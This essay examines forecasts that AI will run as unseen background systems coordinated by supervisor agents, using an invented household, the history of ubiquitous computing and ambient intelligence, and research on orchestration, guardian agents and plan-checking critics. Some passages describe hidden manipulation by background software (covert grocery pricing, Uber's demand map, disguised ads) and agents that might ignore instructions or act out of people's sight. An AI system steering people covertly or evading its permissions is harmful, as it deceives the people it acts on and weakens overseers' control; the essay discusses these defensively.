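# AI as unseen infrastructure: background systems, supervisor agents and the people they act on

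## What does it mean to say that most AI will run unseen under a supervisor?

A *background system* is an AI system that acts on events or sensor data without a person asking it to at that moment. Spam filters and the programs banks use to hold suspicious card payments are old examples. Newer ones turn down the heating when a house empties or raise an alarm when an old person falls. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, by contrast, waits for a message, answers it and waits again.

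Consultants and technology writers often forecast that background systems will become the normal form of AI. Deloitte's *AI everywhere* compares AI with electricity and with HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, and expects it to become so basic "that we stop noticing it". Built In's *You Won’t Even Be Able to See the Next AI Breakthrough* makes a similar forecast for workplaces. Companies started with "sidecar" tools that ran beside their main systems, and from 2026 they would build AI into the workflows themselves, where it would allocate resources and predict when machines need maintenance. A more elaborate version of the forecast adds a supervisor, because many separate systems in one building would get in each other's way. The supervisor assigns their work, settles their conflicts and decides what is worth a person's attention.

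The elaborate version combines three claims: AI systems will be everywhere, most of them will go unnoticed, and a supervisor agent will coordinate them. People tend to accept or reject them together, but any one could be true without the others.

Technology can become widespread without disappearing from view. Streitz and Nixon, in *The disappearing computer*, expected computers to vanish from view at the same rate as information technology spread, which makes some sense, since nobody can attend to a hundred devices at once. But screens spread too, and they stayed visible. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, cites a market-research estimate that the average American in 2016 spent nearly 11 hours a day looking at them. Unseen software also doesn't need a supervisor. A spam filter goes unnoticed without one. And the supervisor agent that Amazon's cloud business offered in December 2024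 did not work in the background. According to AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)*, the first release served only live chat, so every job began with somebody typing. Gartner (2025), a market-research firm, predicts that 70% of AI applications will use several agents by 2028. Even if that comes true, those agents won't necessarily have a supervisor, because they can also deal with one another as equals.

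### An invented flat

The household and numbers in this example are invented. Two adults share a flat with the grandmother of one of them, and a paid carer visits her every evening. Eight background systems run in the flat: the heating, the door lock, a car charger, grocery ordering, a fall sensor in the grandmother's room, an energy meter, a camera in the hall and a shared calendar. A ninth program supervises them.

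At five on a winter afternoon, the price of electricity triples from 0.30 to 0.90 euros a kilowatt-hour, and it will stay there until nine. The car has just come home nearly empty. Charging it for four hours at seven kilowatts would cost 25.20 euros now and 8.40 euros at the ordinary price. But the calendar shows that one of the adults is driving to a night shift at ten, and an hour of charging after nine may not be enough. The heating is also electric. Letting the flat cool by two degrees would save money, but the grandmother, who sits still most of the evening, would feel it first. The carer is due at half past six. The lock has a code for her, and the camera will record her in the hall. The grocery service is about to place an order that includes the grandmother's food.

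Most of these systems can be simple. The heating controller may only follow a schedule learned from the household's habits. Grocery ordering better suits what the trade calls an *ambient agent*, a background system built on a language model that is started by events and can take several steps with tools. Such an agent could read a new calendar entry about guests on Saturday, check what is in the cupboard, compare two shops and fill a basket before anyone asks it to. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025), written for the software company LangChain, says that these agents respond to a stream of events and can work on several at once, whereas a chatbot needs a human message to start and holds one conversation at a time.

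"Ambient" does not mean the same as "always-on". *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "always-on" for agents whose behaviour depends on stored state from earlier interactions (preferences, permissions, unfinished tasks), whether or not they run continuously. A chatbot that remembers its user's preferences for months is always-on in this sense, even though it waits for a message before it acts. An old mechanical thermostat runs day and night but isn't always-on, because it stores nothing from earlier interactions. The distinction matters in the flat because stored state can authorise actions. The paper gives the example of a saved credential that keeps granting access long after its owner meant it to lapse. A door code for a carer who left in October would be one such credential.

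### The supervisor, and what it is not

In AWS's description, a *supervisor agent* breaks down a request, hands the parts to specialised subagents and merges their results into a single response. AWS has since closed the product to new customers, according to its *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, and directs developers to a newer toolkit. Other companies call the same thing an orchestrator or a lead agent. The supervisor in the flat also settles conflicts between systems, such as the one between the charger and the electricity bill, and decides what to tell people. That last duty deserves the most scrutiny, since the adults can hardly object to a decision they never hear about.

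*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that comes fairly close to this arrangement. A small set of language-model agents, each with its own role, runs permanently on a home's central hub. In live demonstrations, the agents worked out a vague request together, resolved a conflict and kept a timeline of how they had done so, and rejected out-of-date or unauthorised commands before any device acted on them. These demonstrations show that such a system can be built, but they provide much less evidence about what it would be like for a family to live with it over months.

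A single general assistant with access to every device, in place of the nine programs, could take the price, the calendar and the grandmother's room into account together, and there would be no separate agents to conflict. The usual reason for dividing the work is scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a research tool in which a lead agent directs several subagents. It reports that this design does well when work can run in parallel, when there is too much material for one model to take in at once, and when there are many complicated tools to operate. It says the design is a poor fit when all the agents must share the same context or when one agent's work depends heavily on another's. Anthropic also said that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time, but that judgement dates from the period of Claude Opus 4, which is old for this field. Epoch AI's *Why future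 AI agents will be trained to work together* accepts that large gains come only from tasks that split into fairly independent parts, but expects most economically relevant tasks to split that way.

The flat is hard to classify by these criteria. It has many tools, which favours specialists, but nearly every decision this evening depends on something else. Charging depends on the night shift, and heating depends on who is at home and how cold she gets. A single assistant might well do better here, so the forecast of many systems under one supervisor needs another reason for dividing the work. The most likely reason is commercial, since the boiler, the car and the groceries come from different companies, and each will probably bring its own software.

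Supervisor agents also differ from *guardian agents*, which watch other systems and can warn or block but do not assign their work. Gartner coined the term and distinguishes three uses: reviewers check what an AI system has produced, monitors track what it does so that a person or another system can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions while they are under way. The two terms are easy to confuse because Gartner's market guide of February 2026, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), defines guardian agents as agents that "supervise AI agents". In the flat, a guardian agent might refuse any command that takes the grandmother's bedroom below 19 degrees, but it would not decide when to charge the car.

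*Escalation* is when a system passes a decision to a person. Chase distinguishes three forms, using the example of an email assistant. The agent can notify the user, such as by flagging a contract it has no power to sign. It can ask a question, such as whether the user wants to attend a conference. Or it can submit an action for review, such as an email it has drafted and will hold until the user approves. The supervisor in the flat could do all three before dinner by reporting that the price has tripled, asking how far the night shift is, and submitting a grocery order for approval.

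All three would go to the adults' phones. The carer gets none of them, although the lock logs her arrival and the camera films it. She is a *bystander*, someone who is affected by a system but did not install it and cannot change its settings. Guests, tenants and hospital patients are often in the same position. The grandmother is too, even in her own home, if the settings are on a phone she does not use.

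### Two meanings of "invisible"

The carer's position shows that the word the whole forecast rests on is ambiguous. Its most famous use is in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article by Mark Weiser from his programme at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for filling ordinary rooms with small networked computers. Weiser applied it to things people use without paying attention to them, as someone who can read takes in a street sign without consciously reading it. Electric motors were another of his examples. A factory once had a single engine that drove every machine through shafts and pulleys; then motors became cheap enough to put one in each tool, and later many in one machine. Weiser found 22 motors and 25 solenoids (small electromagnetic actuators) in the shop manual of a typical car. A careful driver might be able to tell when each motor runs, but would gain nothing by it. *The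 World is Not a Desktop* (Weiser, 1993) compares a good tool to eyeglasses, because the wearer looks at the world and not at the lenses. The essay also rejects "intelligent agents" for making the computer too much the centre of attention.

The other meaning of "unseen" is that people do not know that a system exists or how it affects them. Suppose that the grocery service shows this household higher prices than its neighbours pay, because its records suggest that nobody in the flat compares shops. The adults know about the app but cannot see how it affects their bill. Susser describes similar real cases, one of them taken from the legal scholar Ryan Calo and the sociologist Alex Rosenblat. The ride-hailing company Uber used to show its drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra pay in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures and kept the colours, so drivers who had learned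 to follow the colours could keep doing so without knowing what a trip would earn. In another of Susser's cases, Garmin's fitness app displayed health tips when it detected that a user had walked less than usual, and one of the tips was a disguised advertisement for a 40-dollar sleep programme.

Weiser's argument for invisibility does not apply to cases like these. He argues, roughly, that attention is scarce and that a practised user can work a good tool without thinking about it, which leaves the user free to think about the task. This assumes that the user has learned the tool, that the task is the user's own, and that the user can notice the tool again when something goes wrong, as when a hammer fails to drive the nail (an example that Susser borrows from the philosopher Martin Heidegger). None of these assumptions holds for the hidden grocery price. Nobody in the flat has learned to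 use it, it performs a task for the shop, and when it overcharges them, the basket looks like any other.

The two meanings are still easy to confuse. Within a few lines, Deloitte moves from AI that people stop noticing to AI that they "won't even know" is there, and compares both to electricity. The comparison fits only the first, because people know their homes have electricity and get bills for it.

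Susser argues that the first kind of invisibility helps to produce the second, because people stop paying attention to a familiar app and are then less likely to notice when it begins to steer them. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence and argue that it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to act on their own reasons. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims online technology causes a loss of autonomy has to show it by experiment. That demand seems fair. But even if they are right, the hidden price does not become acceptable, because the household still pays more than its neighbours for a reason nobody has told it.

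Weiser saw part of this danger. In his 1991 article, he warned that hundreds of linked computers in a room, all able to sense the people near them, could serve a totalitarian state very well, and that one "rogue" device could record everything in the room. He hoped that building in encryption from the start would keep private data private. Encryption protects the hall camera's footage from strangers, but the carer can still be recorded without knowing there is a camera.

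She also shows why it is a mistake to sort systems into visible and invisible ones. Weiser wrote in 1993 that tools are invisible only in a context of use, not in themselves, and the camera is an example. The adults chose it, screwed it to the wall and forgot about it, so it is invisible to them in the way that eyeglasses are. To a carer on her first visit who hasn't been told about it, the same camera is invisible in the way that the grocery price is.

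### Most of what?

"Most AI" has no meaning until somebody says what to count, and in the flat the answer depends on the measure. Background systems easily outnumber chatbots, with nine programs at work against perhaps one chatbot on each adult's phone. The difference in the number of decisions is far larger. A heating controller that reconsiders every five minutes makes 48 decisions between five and nine o'clock, while an adult who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe gets one answer. Nearly all of the 48 will be decisions to change nothing, though, and it is not obvious that they should count the same as the one that lets the bedroom cool.

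Measuring by computation could easily reverse the result. Comparing two temperatures takes almost no computation, while writing a recipe with a large language model takes much more. Supervision can also add a lot. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, in the newsletter theaiengineer, reports that Anthropic's research tool, with its lead agent and three to five subagents, uses about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. But a person starts each of those jobs by asking a question. If such tools became dominant, most AI computation might run under a supervisor while hardly any of it ran unseen.

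Market researchers measure AI by spending. Gartner expected in 2025 that guardian agents, which supervise other AI systems, would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal over several steps) by 2030. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that they currently account for under 1% of what businesses spend on agentic AI, and its forecast of 5 to 7% by 2028. These figures are a poor guide to how much AI runs in the background, because they cover the guardian agents and not the systems they supervise. A heating controller whose software comes with the boiler may never appear in an AI budget. Someone planning power stations should probably count computation, an investor should count spending, and the useful number for the carer in the hall is how many of the evening's decisions concern her.

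## Where did the forecast come from, and how did earlier versions turn out?

The idea of computing that nobody notices is about 35 years old, and Weiser, who made it famous, did not want it to include a supervisor. In his 1991 article, he set a goal of "hundreds of computers per room". He arrived at that number by counting the things in an ordinary room that already carry information. There might be more than 100 small ones (wall notes, book spines, labels on controls, clocks), 10 or 20 the size of a sheet of paper, and one or two the size of a blackboard. His laboratory built a computer for each size and called them tabs, pads and boards.

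Hardly any of this called for clever software, and Weiser wrote that "no revolution in artificial intelligence is needed." Olivetti's research laboratory in Cambridge had developed the active badge, a clip-on computer that let receivers around a building track who was where. This location data was enough to open a door for the right person, forward a phone call to the room she was in, and even fill in her diary. If several people wearing badges spend an hour in one room, they are probably holding a meeting, and the file on the room's display is probably what the meeting is about.

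The article's scenario follows an office worker called Sal through a morning. Her alarm clock detects that she is tossing about and says "Coffee?", but it recognizes only "yes" and "no". Later, a colleague mentions a woman called Mary, whom Sal can't place. Sal herself searches for large meetings in the past two weeks with people who were new to her, and finds Mary on the list. No program screens her messages or settles disputes between her devices.

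Weiser expected this to become the dominant way of using computers within 20 years, so by about 2011. He was confident about cheap processors and displays, but much less so about software and networks. He thought it might be impossible even to find all the computers in a room full of small ones that come and go. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1996) used a looser date from the market-research firm IDC, predicting that ubiquitous computing would overtake the personal computer between 2005 and 2020.

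### The case against the butler

In an October 1992 talk, *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser argued against "interface agents", programs that were supposed to know their user well and act as an assistant. He criticised a comparison between the ideal computer and a long-serving English butler who knows his employer's habits, friends and goals. His best counterexample is a cockpit agent that behaves like a co-pilot, watching the instruments and shouting "collision, collision, go right and down" when another aircraft gets too close. Weiser preferred a cockpit that always showed the surrounding airspace in the background, so that the pilot would no more fly into another plane than walk into a wall.

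Some of Weiser's other objections also apply to today's supervisor agents. He listed the usefulness of hierarchy among the "myths" behind agents, and remarked that presidents have little control over the bureaucracies below them. He also disliked agents gathering everything about a person in one place, and wanted information to stay partial and scattered. In his 1993 essay, he added that keeping even two people working smoothly together takes a lot of time and attention, so a computer modelled on a human helper would probably need the same.

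In the slides for the talk, Weiser also conceded that a good butler is invisible too, that people may want a butler more than a better life, and that an agent is the better model for filtering information and controlling who can reach a person. Those two tasks are a large part of what a supervisor agent does. The current forecast keeps Weiser's room full of unnoticed computers but brings back the butler, mainly for the work he thought it might do well.

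The combination shifts control of attention from the person to the system, because a supervisor decides what is worth telling them. For Weiser and Brown, a calm technology sits at the edge of a person's awareness and moves to the centre when it matters, as an engine does when a driver hears an odd noise. Their favourite example was the Dangling String, in which the artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung eight feet of plastic string from a small motor wired to an office network. The string twitched with each bit of traffic and whirled noisily when the network was busy. People in the nearby offices stopped noticing it, but they could still tell when the network was unusually busy. In Weiser and Brown's view, "the individual, not the environment, must be in charge" of what moves from the edge to the centre.

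In the invented flat, a designer who followed Weiser and Brown might put a lamp in the kitchen that glows redder as the price of electricity rises. Everyone in the room could see it, including the carer, and somebody would decide whether the car needed charging now. A supervisor agent postpones the charging itself, without a lamp, and perhaps sends a message to one phone. That saves the household more effort, but its members lose their rough sense of what a normal evening looks like, which is one way they could notice that the agent has got something wrong.

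Weiser's own position had a gap, though. In the same talk he complained that agents did not go far enough, and wished for an "anticipatory computer, that needs no commands". Such a computer would have to guess what people would have asked for, and it is hard to see how it would then differ from a butler. Badges that report who is in which room also provide little basis for those guesses.

### Dimitrios and his digital double

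Agents returned to the forecast in Europe, under the name "ambient intelligence". Eli Zelkha and his colleagues at Palo Alto Ventures coined the term in the late 1990s while advising the electronics company Philips, and the European Commission's advisory group on information technology adopted it in 1999. Burgelman, in *Slow food, slow growth, slow ICT*, recalls that European policy makers wanted their own vision, one that went beyond the infrastructure vision coming mainly from the United States. Punie (2003), in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, treats the term as close to what Weiser had in mind, but ambient intelligence required much more of the software, which was supposed to recognise individuals, respond to speech and gesture, and even hold an intelligent conversation.

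The advisory group commissioned scenarios of what this might be like for ordinary people in 2010. Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001) compiled four of them in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, drawing on workshops with more than 35 experts, under a working group chaired by a Philips executive. They insisted that the scenarios "are not predictions". The exercise was meant to help decide what research the European Union should fund next. Three of the scenarios follow a travelling saleswoman called Maria, a commuter called Carmen and a study group. The other, about a man called Dimitrios, comes closest to the supervisor in today's forecast.

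Dimitrios is 32 and works for a large food company. At four in the afternoon he is having coffee with his boss and doesn't want to be interrupted much. He wears a "D-Me" (Digital Me) in his clothes, which has spent two years learning from what he does and whom he talks to. It answers unimportant calls by itself, in the caller's language and in a good imitation of his voice. At ten past four his wife rings. The D-Me compares his situation (who is speaking around him, where he is) with the call (her voice, the subject, how upset she sounds), then talks to her as him to negotiate a delay.

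Meanwhile, the D-Me receives a query from the device of an old man in a nearby metro station who has left home without his heart medicine. Dimitrios takes the same drug. The D-Me doesn't reveal Dimitrios's identity or offer his help, but it sends the old man's device a list of pharmacies and alternative drugs. That device selects what to pass on to the old man. By now the D-Me has reclassified the call from Dimitrios's wife as pressing, and it rings Dimitrios. Their son needs help with his homework about Egypt.

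In present-day terms, the D-Me handles several jobs at once, exchanges information with another person's agent and escalates one matter to its owner. Ducatel and colleagues also anticipated problems. Dimitrios meant to update the device's initial settings but never did. His wife hates the device, suspects him of leading parallel lives and would much rather speak to him by phone straight away. The experts asked for an off-switch within everybody's reach, because they thought such technology could easily feel like "them controlling us".

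### How the scenarios turned out

The technologist Terence Eden (2026) reviewed all four scenarios on their 25th anniversary in *How close are we to a vision for 2010?*, a post on his personal blog. He finds that several of the D-Me's parts now exist. Cloned voices are nearly convincing, although he thinks most people would rather send a quick text. Live translation works well enough for two children to talk across languages. In the scenario, people stopped carrying phones because public screens were everywhere, but in reality people kept their phones and payphones disappeared.

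Eden judges that "we are nowhere close" to a device that learns from its owner and can be trusted to reply for him. That is a little harsh for 2026, when an email assistant can read a message, draft a reply and hold it for approval. But drafting a reply for approval is much easier than replying to a man's wife while pretending to be him.

Ducatel and colleagues set their scenario in 2010, but in an annex they wrote that they did not expect machines to recognise speech reliably in everyday surroundings by then, and that the decisions the D-Me makes were technically very hard. By their own reckoning, the story could not happen that year, so the device's absence is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems.

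In the other scenarios, Eden finds that most of the predicted sensing, paying and communicating has come true. Cars unlock as the driver approaches and start at the press of a button, groceries wait in lockers, and cameras read number plates to bill drivers for entering city centres. The predictions that failed were mostly about agents acting on someone's behalf. Maria's agent was supposed to bargain with the agents of her hotel and car-rental company over access to the city centre, and Eden rates that prediction "not even close". Carmen's was supposed to tell her that a Chardonnay she liked was on offer. He says people instead got something more like a push notification from the shop.

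He blames a lack of open standards, since the dominant companies want everything to go through their own systems. Ducatel and colleagues had foreseen this requirement. Their experts thought devices would need common platforms by about 2003 or 2004, either through a deliberate effort to make open ones or through deals between manufacturers.

Researchers were not much closer by 2010. In *Ambient Intelligence*, José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010) described a field driven from its beginning by a particular vision. In a passage that *AmI Innovation Narrative* quotes, they complained that much of the effort still went into building systems, "very often from scratch", to make the scenarios possible. After ten years, they would have expected a stock of lasting principles and solved problems.

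### What arrived while the laboratories waited

By 2007 there was already a good case that ubiquitous computing had arrived, and that the people working on it had failed to notice because it did not look like Sal's house. Nearly half of the papers at the field's main conference between 2001 and 2004 described a world that was about to begin. In Singapore, meanwhile, 92% of people owned a mobile phone by the end of 2004, and they called taxis by texting a code that identified where they stood. Since 1998 the city had automatically charged drivers for entering its centre, using a smart card and a radio unit in each car. An automatic toll like Carmen's, which the European experts placed in one of their more distant futures, had been running there for more than two years when their report came out.

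South Korea departed even further from the plan, as people developed habits around the technology that no laboratory had designed for. The country had some of the best home connections in the world, but gaming arcades with up to 200 computers flourished because Koreans regarded the home as private and gaming as social. Yet 40% of Korean mobile internet users said they used it at home, even though their home connections were faster.

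None of it was seamless or invisible. The devices were conspicuous and carried brand names, coverage came and went, standards clashed, and people had to think about their bills. Older infrastructure is uneven too. Railways are still messy after a century and a half, and sewers look uniform only to people who don't have to repair them. If all infrastructure is like this, the seamless version will never arrive, which weakens the objection that this is not yet what Weiser meant. The 2001 report partly acknowledges this unevenness in its description of Maria's world, which has "oases of intelligence" in airports and hotels but gaps between them, so she still has to carry several portable devices most of the time.

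The phone only partly fits Weiser's forecast. He wanted pads to be like scrap paper, with no identity of their own, and wrote in the 1991 article that a pad people had to carry from place to place would be "a failure". People now carry their phones everywhere, lock them with a fingerprint and look at them constantly. Punie had already noted in 2003 that mobile phones were one of the great consumer successes of the 1990s, while smart homes had attracted relatively little interest after more than a decade.

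This suggests that the capable systems in the present forecast will probably spread unevenly, as additions to what people already own. A supervisor agent in an ordinary home would have to work with a boiler and a door lock made in different decades, and somebody would have to keep them all working together.

### A dull utility and a set of services

Later versions of the forecast mostly left out the furniture but still predicted that people would stop noticing the technology. Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the magazine *Wired*, wrote there in 2014 that AI would become "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness running behind everything". He expected it to be a "supremely boring" utility, like water or power, that would supply as much intelligence as people wanted and no more than they needed, and that they would notice only when it failed. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) quotes the article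 with approval and contrasts Kelly's picture with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*.

In Kelly's version, AI is unseen but there is no supervisor. His comparison with electricity makes AI sound docile because the customer makes all the choices, including which rooms to light. The comparison fails once the AI system starts deciding what the customer needs. It also assumes that failures are easy to spot. People notice at once when a lamp goes out, but they may not notice when a supervisor misjudges which message matters, because everything keeps running.

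The forecast's idea of many separate systems comes from K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that advanced AI was likely to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Many people in AI safety had pictured a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler replied that a collection of services could be just as capable overall, because some services could divide up large jobs and others could develop new services to fill gaps. He was writing about the safety of very powerful AI and said little about whether people would notice the services, but he gave a reason to expect many systems even if one very general system were technically possible.

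Between 2024 and 2026, the consultancies combined these ideas. Deloitte's comparison of AI with electricity is close to Kelly's, and Gartner's prediction that most AI applications will soon use several agents resembles Drexler's. Both firms sell advice to companies on what technology to buy, so their forecasts are evidence that the idea is popular but very little evidence that it is true. The same caution applies to an article from Duke CE, an executive-education business. *AI is becoming normal* predicts that AI will go "from mundane to invisible" in the second half of this decade, though its author worries that the dullness of "the new electricity" will keep people from noticing the problems.

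### Do language models rescue the old forecast?

People who still believe the forecast can reply that earlier versions failed because the old systems could not interpret anything their designers had not prepared for, and that this limitation has gone away. Ducatel and colleagues identified what was needed in 2001. They said that programs that worked in one narrow field at a time, from highly structured databases, would have to give way to programs that could work across fields at a very general level. Large language models do that. They can read a badly written calendar entry, connect it with a delivery notice and answer a question about both.

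In the 1993 essay, Weiser wrote that he would start to believe in voice computers, for limited uses, once he could send his machine an email and have it work out what he meant. An ordinary chatbot now meets that condition. A language model can also give a sensible opinion on the question at the centre of the Dimitrios story, whether a child's homework is worth interrupting a coffee break for. In 2001 a programmer would have had to write a rule for that decision.

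The reply deals better with interpretation than with access. An agent that understands what someone wants still can't bargain with a hotel that doesn't want to bargain, or command a boiler whose maker has closed it to outsiders. Eden thinks language models can do some of the study group's tasks convincingly, but that nobody has integrated them into anything complex enough. Research prototypes have begun that integration inside single homes. Language models may also make the lack of standards less of an obstacle, because an agent that can read a web page or operate an app through its screen needs less cooperation from the company behind it. That would be a real change from 2007, although a company that objects can usually block the agent.

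Better interpretation also does not help Dimitrios's wife. She wanted to talk to her husband and never complained that the D-Me misunderstood her. However accurately it interpreted her, she would still have had to go through it to reach him.

### Two rival forecasts

One rival forecast is that people will live with highly visible AI, as a personal assistant or companion with a name and a voice. In his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, imagined everyone having an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals. He expected people's main computing devices to be glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He is no more neutral than the consultancies, because Meta sells such glasses.

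But the history supports him. When people could choose between a clever room and a personal handheld device, they bought the device, and Weiser himself suspected in 1992 that people wanted the butler. A visible assistant also has practical advantages. Its owner can ask what it did, correct it in a sentence, or tell it to stop. People also discover many of their preferences only when asked, and a system that never speaks has to infer those preferences from behaviour.

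This forecast is weak because it covers only part of the work. People don't want to keep discussing routine matters such as heating with a companion. A likely outcome is that they will talk to a visible assistant, which will supervise background systems they don't talk to. Duke CE's article predicts household androids as "assistants, friends and companions" a few lines before it predicts invisible AI, and the two predictions are compatible. Whether the visible assistant will tell people enough about the background systems is still disputed.

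The other rival is one general agent that makes the specialised systems unnecessary. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company wanted to merge its two families of models into systems that could use all its tools and handle a very wide range of tasks. The argument for a single agent is that people divide work among specialists because no one person can do everything. As general models improve, dividing the work helps less, but handing it over still causes problems, such as details getting lost in a summary or two agents acting on different versions of the plan. This argument is stronger if models keep improving quickly, and it implies that supervisors of many agents are a stopgap.

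The case for a general agent is much less convincing for simple controllers such as thermostats. A thermostat costs little, responds at once and works without the internet, and replacing it with a large model would gain nothing. So a general agent would probably replace the specialised language-model agents and leave the simple controllers in place. A single agent can also contain several systems. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users saw one chat window, but a router behind it passed each question to a faster or a slower model. A household might therefore be unable to tell one general agent from a supervisor directing specialised agents. In both cases a single system would hold information on nearly every part of the residents' lives, which is the arrangement Weiser argued against in 1992.

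## How does a supervisor agent coordinate many background systems?

A supervisor agent repeats a cycle. It learns of an event, decides whether to respond, assigns the work, checks the results, and then acts or asks a person. Most of this cycle is older than language models. Engineers at IBM developed an early version in the early 2000s to coordinate servers and databases in data centres.

In 2001, IBM feared that companies' computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to run, and proposed *autonomic computing*, software that manages itself according to an administrator's goals. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess described how such software might work in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), and expected that people would one day take as little interest in its operations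 as in the route of a phone call through the network.

Their basic unit pairs a *managed element*, such as a printer or a database, with an *autonomic manager* that controls it through a four-step loop. Suppose the managed element is the heat pump in the invented flat. The manager would *monitor* the room temperatures and the electricity price, *analyse* them (the grandmother's room will be too cold by six), *plan* a response (run at full power for forty minutes) and *execute* it by sending the command. It would then repeat the loop with new readings. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, which here might include how fast the flat loses heat and what temperatures the household wants.

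Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. Another component then uses the log files and the links between modules to infer which one caused the problem, and only then sends a report to a developer.

Managers could also manage other managers. In lecture slides by IBM (2004), an "orchestrating" manager translates a business goal into objectives for the resources below it and passes them down. A "touchpoint" manager at the bottom turns the objectives it receives into commands. In the flat, the adults' wish for a lower bill might become an instruction to use no more than four kilowatt-hours on heating before eight o'clock, and then a series of compressor settings. The adults could understand the instruction, but probably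 not the settings.

UMBC ebiquity's *Establishing a Flexible Balance Between Humans and Autonomic Managers* (2004), which announced a talk about IBM's programme, says that people would delegate activities to the managers but keep oversight and take control back. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to magnify the consequences of any mistake in their goals. Such mistakes would be hard to trace because goals affect behaviour only indirectly. They wanted these systems to reject dangerous or inconsistent goals and, if that failed, to fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior", which programmers in 2003 had no good way to supply.

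Language models make it much easier to tell a supervisor agent what people want. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes a research system that reads a calendar entry called "Working Hours - in Office" and infers when an electric car has to be ready. With the older design, someone would have had to enter that deadline as a rule.

### From an event to an action

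Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the middle of the cycle in unusual detail, from splitting up a task to merging the results. Unlike a household supervisor, the research tool starts from a user's question, and its agents search for information but don't operate anything. Research on home energy shows the early and late stages more clearly, although most of it uses simulated appliances.

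In the flat, the cycle might begin when a price feed reports that electricity has become more expensive. The supervisor has to decide whether this matters. Most events don't, and a motion sensor in the hall might go off a hundred times a day. Running a large language model for every event would be wasteful, so a sensible designer would filter events with a simple rule first, such as ignoring price changes of less than a fifth. Ding and colleagues count these trigger conditions as part of an agent's stored state. A rule that somebody set last winter can still determine which events the supervisor considers now.

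Next, the supervisor splits up the task. Anthropic's lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its working text, because the system cuts that text off beyond 200,000 tokens, and then creates subagents. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead agent's instructions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. Epoch AI expects fixed rules like these to fade away as companies train models to divide up work for themselves. That would make supervisors more flexible but harder to inspect, because people can't read a model's learned habits the way they can read written rules.

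Each worker then needs a brief. Anthropic found that a good one states the objective, the form of the answer, which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends. When the lead agent wrote only something like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. A brief for the flat's charging agent might ask for the cheapest hours to charge the battery to 40% by seven the next morning. It would say where to find the prices and the battery level, ask for a start time and a cost, and tell the agent to leave the heating alone.

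The brief should come with limited permissions. The charging agent needs to read prices and switch the charger on and off, but it doesn't need to open the front door. Telling it not to is a weak safeguard, because a model can ignore or misread an instruction. The restriction belongs in the software around the model, which supplies its tools, handles its credentials and can hold an action for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness. If the harness gives the charging agent no credential for the lock, the agent can't open the door even if it decides to.

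A worker agent's task can be simple. El Makroum and colleagues use one agent each for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a 7.4-kilowatt car charger, and an orchestrator to coordinate them. The orchestrator fetches the next day's Austrian electricity prices in 96 quarter-hour steps. A wash takes two hours, so the washing-machine agent adds up the prices for every run of eight consecutive steps and recommends the cheapest run that meets the deadline. It replies once, with a start time, a cost and a reason, and the orchestrator turns the recommendation into a schedule of when the machine is on or off. With the only model that did it reliably, scheduling all three appliances took about 33,000 tokens, compared with 13,000 for the washing machine alone.

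Merging the answers is harder in a home than in a research tool. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's research agents don't change each other's surroundings, whereas coding agents that edit the same files can undo each other's work. Appliances are more like the coding agents, because they share a power supply and affect the temperature of the same rooms. If the flat's connection allows 8 kilowatts, running a 7-kilowatt charger and a 2-kilowatt heat pump at full power at the same time would overload it, even if the plan for each is sensible on its own.

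Timing also matters more at home than in research. Anthropic's lead agent waits for a whole group of subagents to finish before it continues, and meanwhile it can't redirect them and they can't coordinate with one another. In research, this mainly causes delay. But if a fall sensor went off while a household supervisor was waiting for a grocery comparison, the alarm would need another route, and the safest is probably one that bypasses the supervisor.

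### Checking the plan and recording what happened

A supervisor agent may explain a plan convincingly even when the home it manages can't carry it out. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, therefore leave the final decision to an ordinary program, which they call a critic. Language models propose a day's schedule for a simulated home with a washing machine, a dishwasher, a car and a heat pump. The critic recalculates the whole day and rejects any schedule that interrupts an appliance's cycle, draws more than 12 kilowatts at once, or takes the temperature outside 22 to 24 degrees during certain hours. It sends the model the reasons for each rejection, and if no schedule passes within six rounds, nothing runs.

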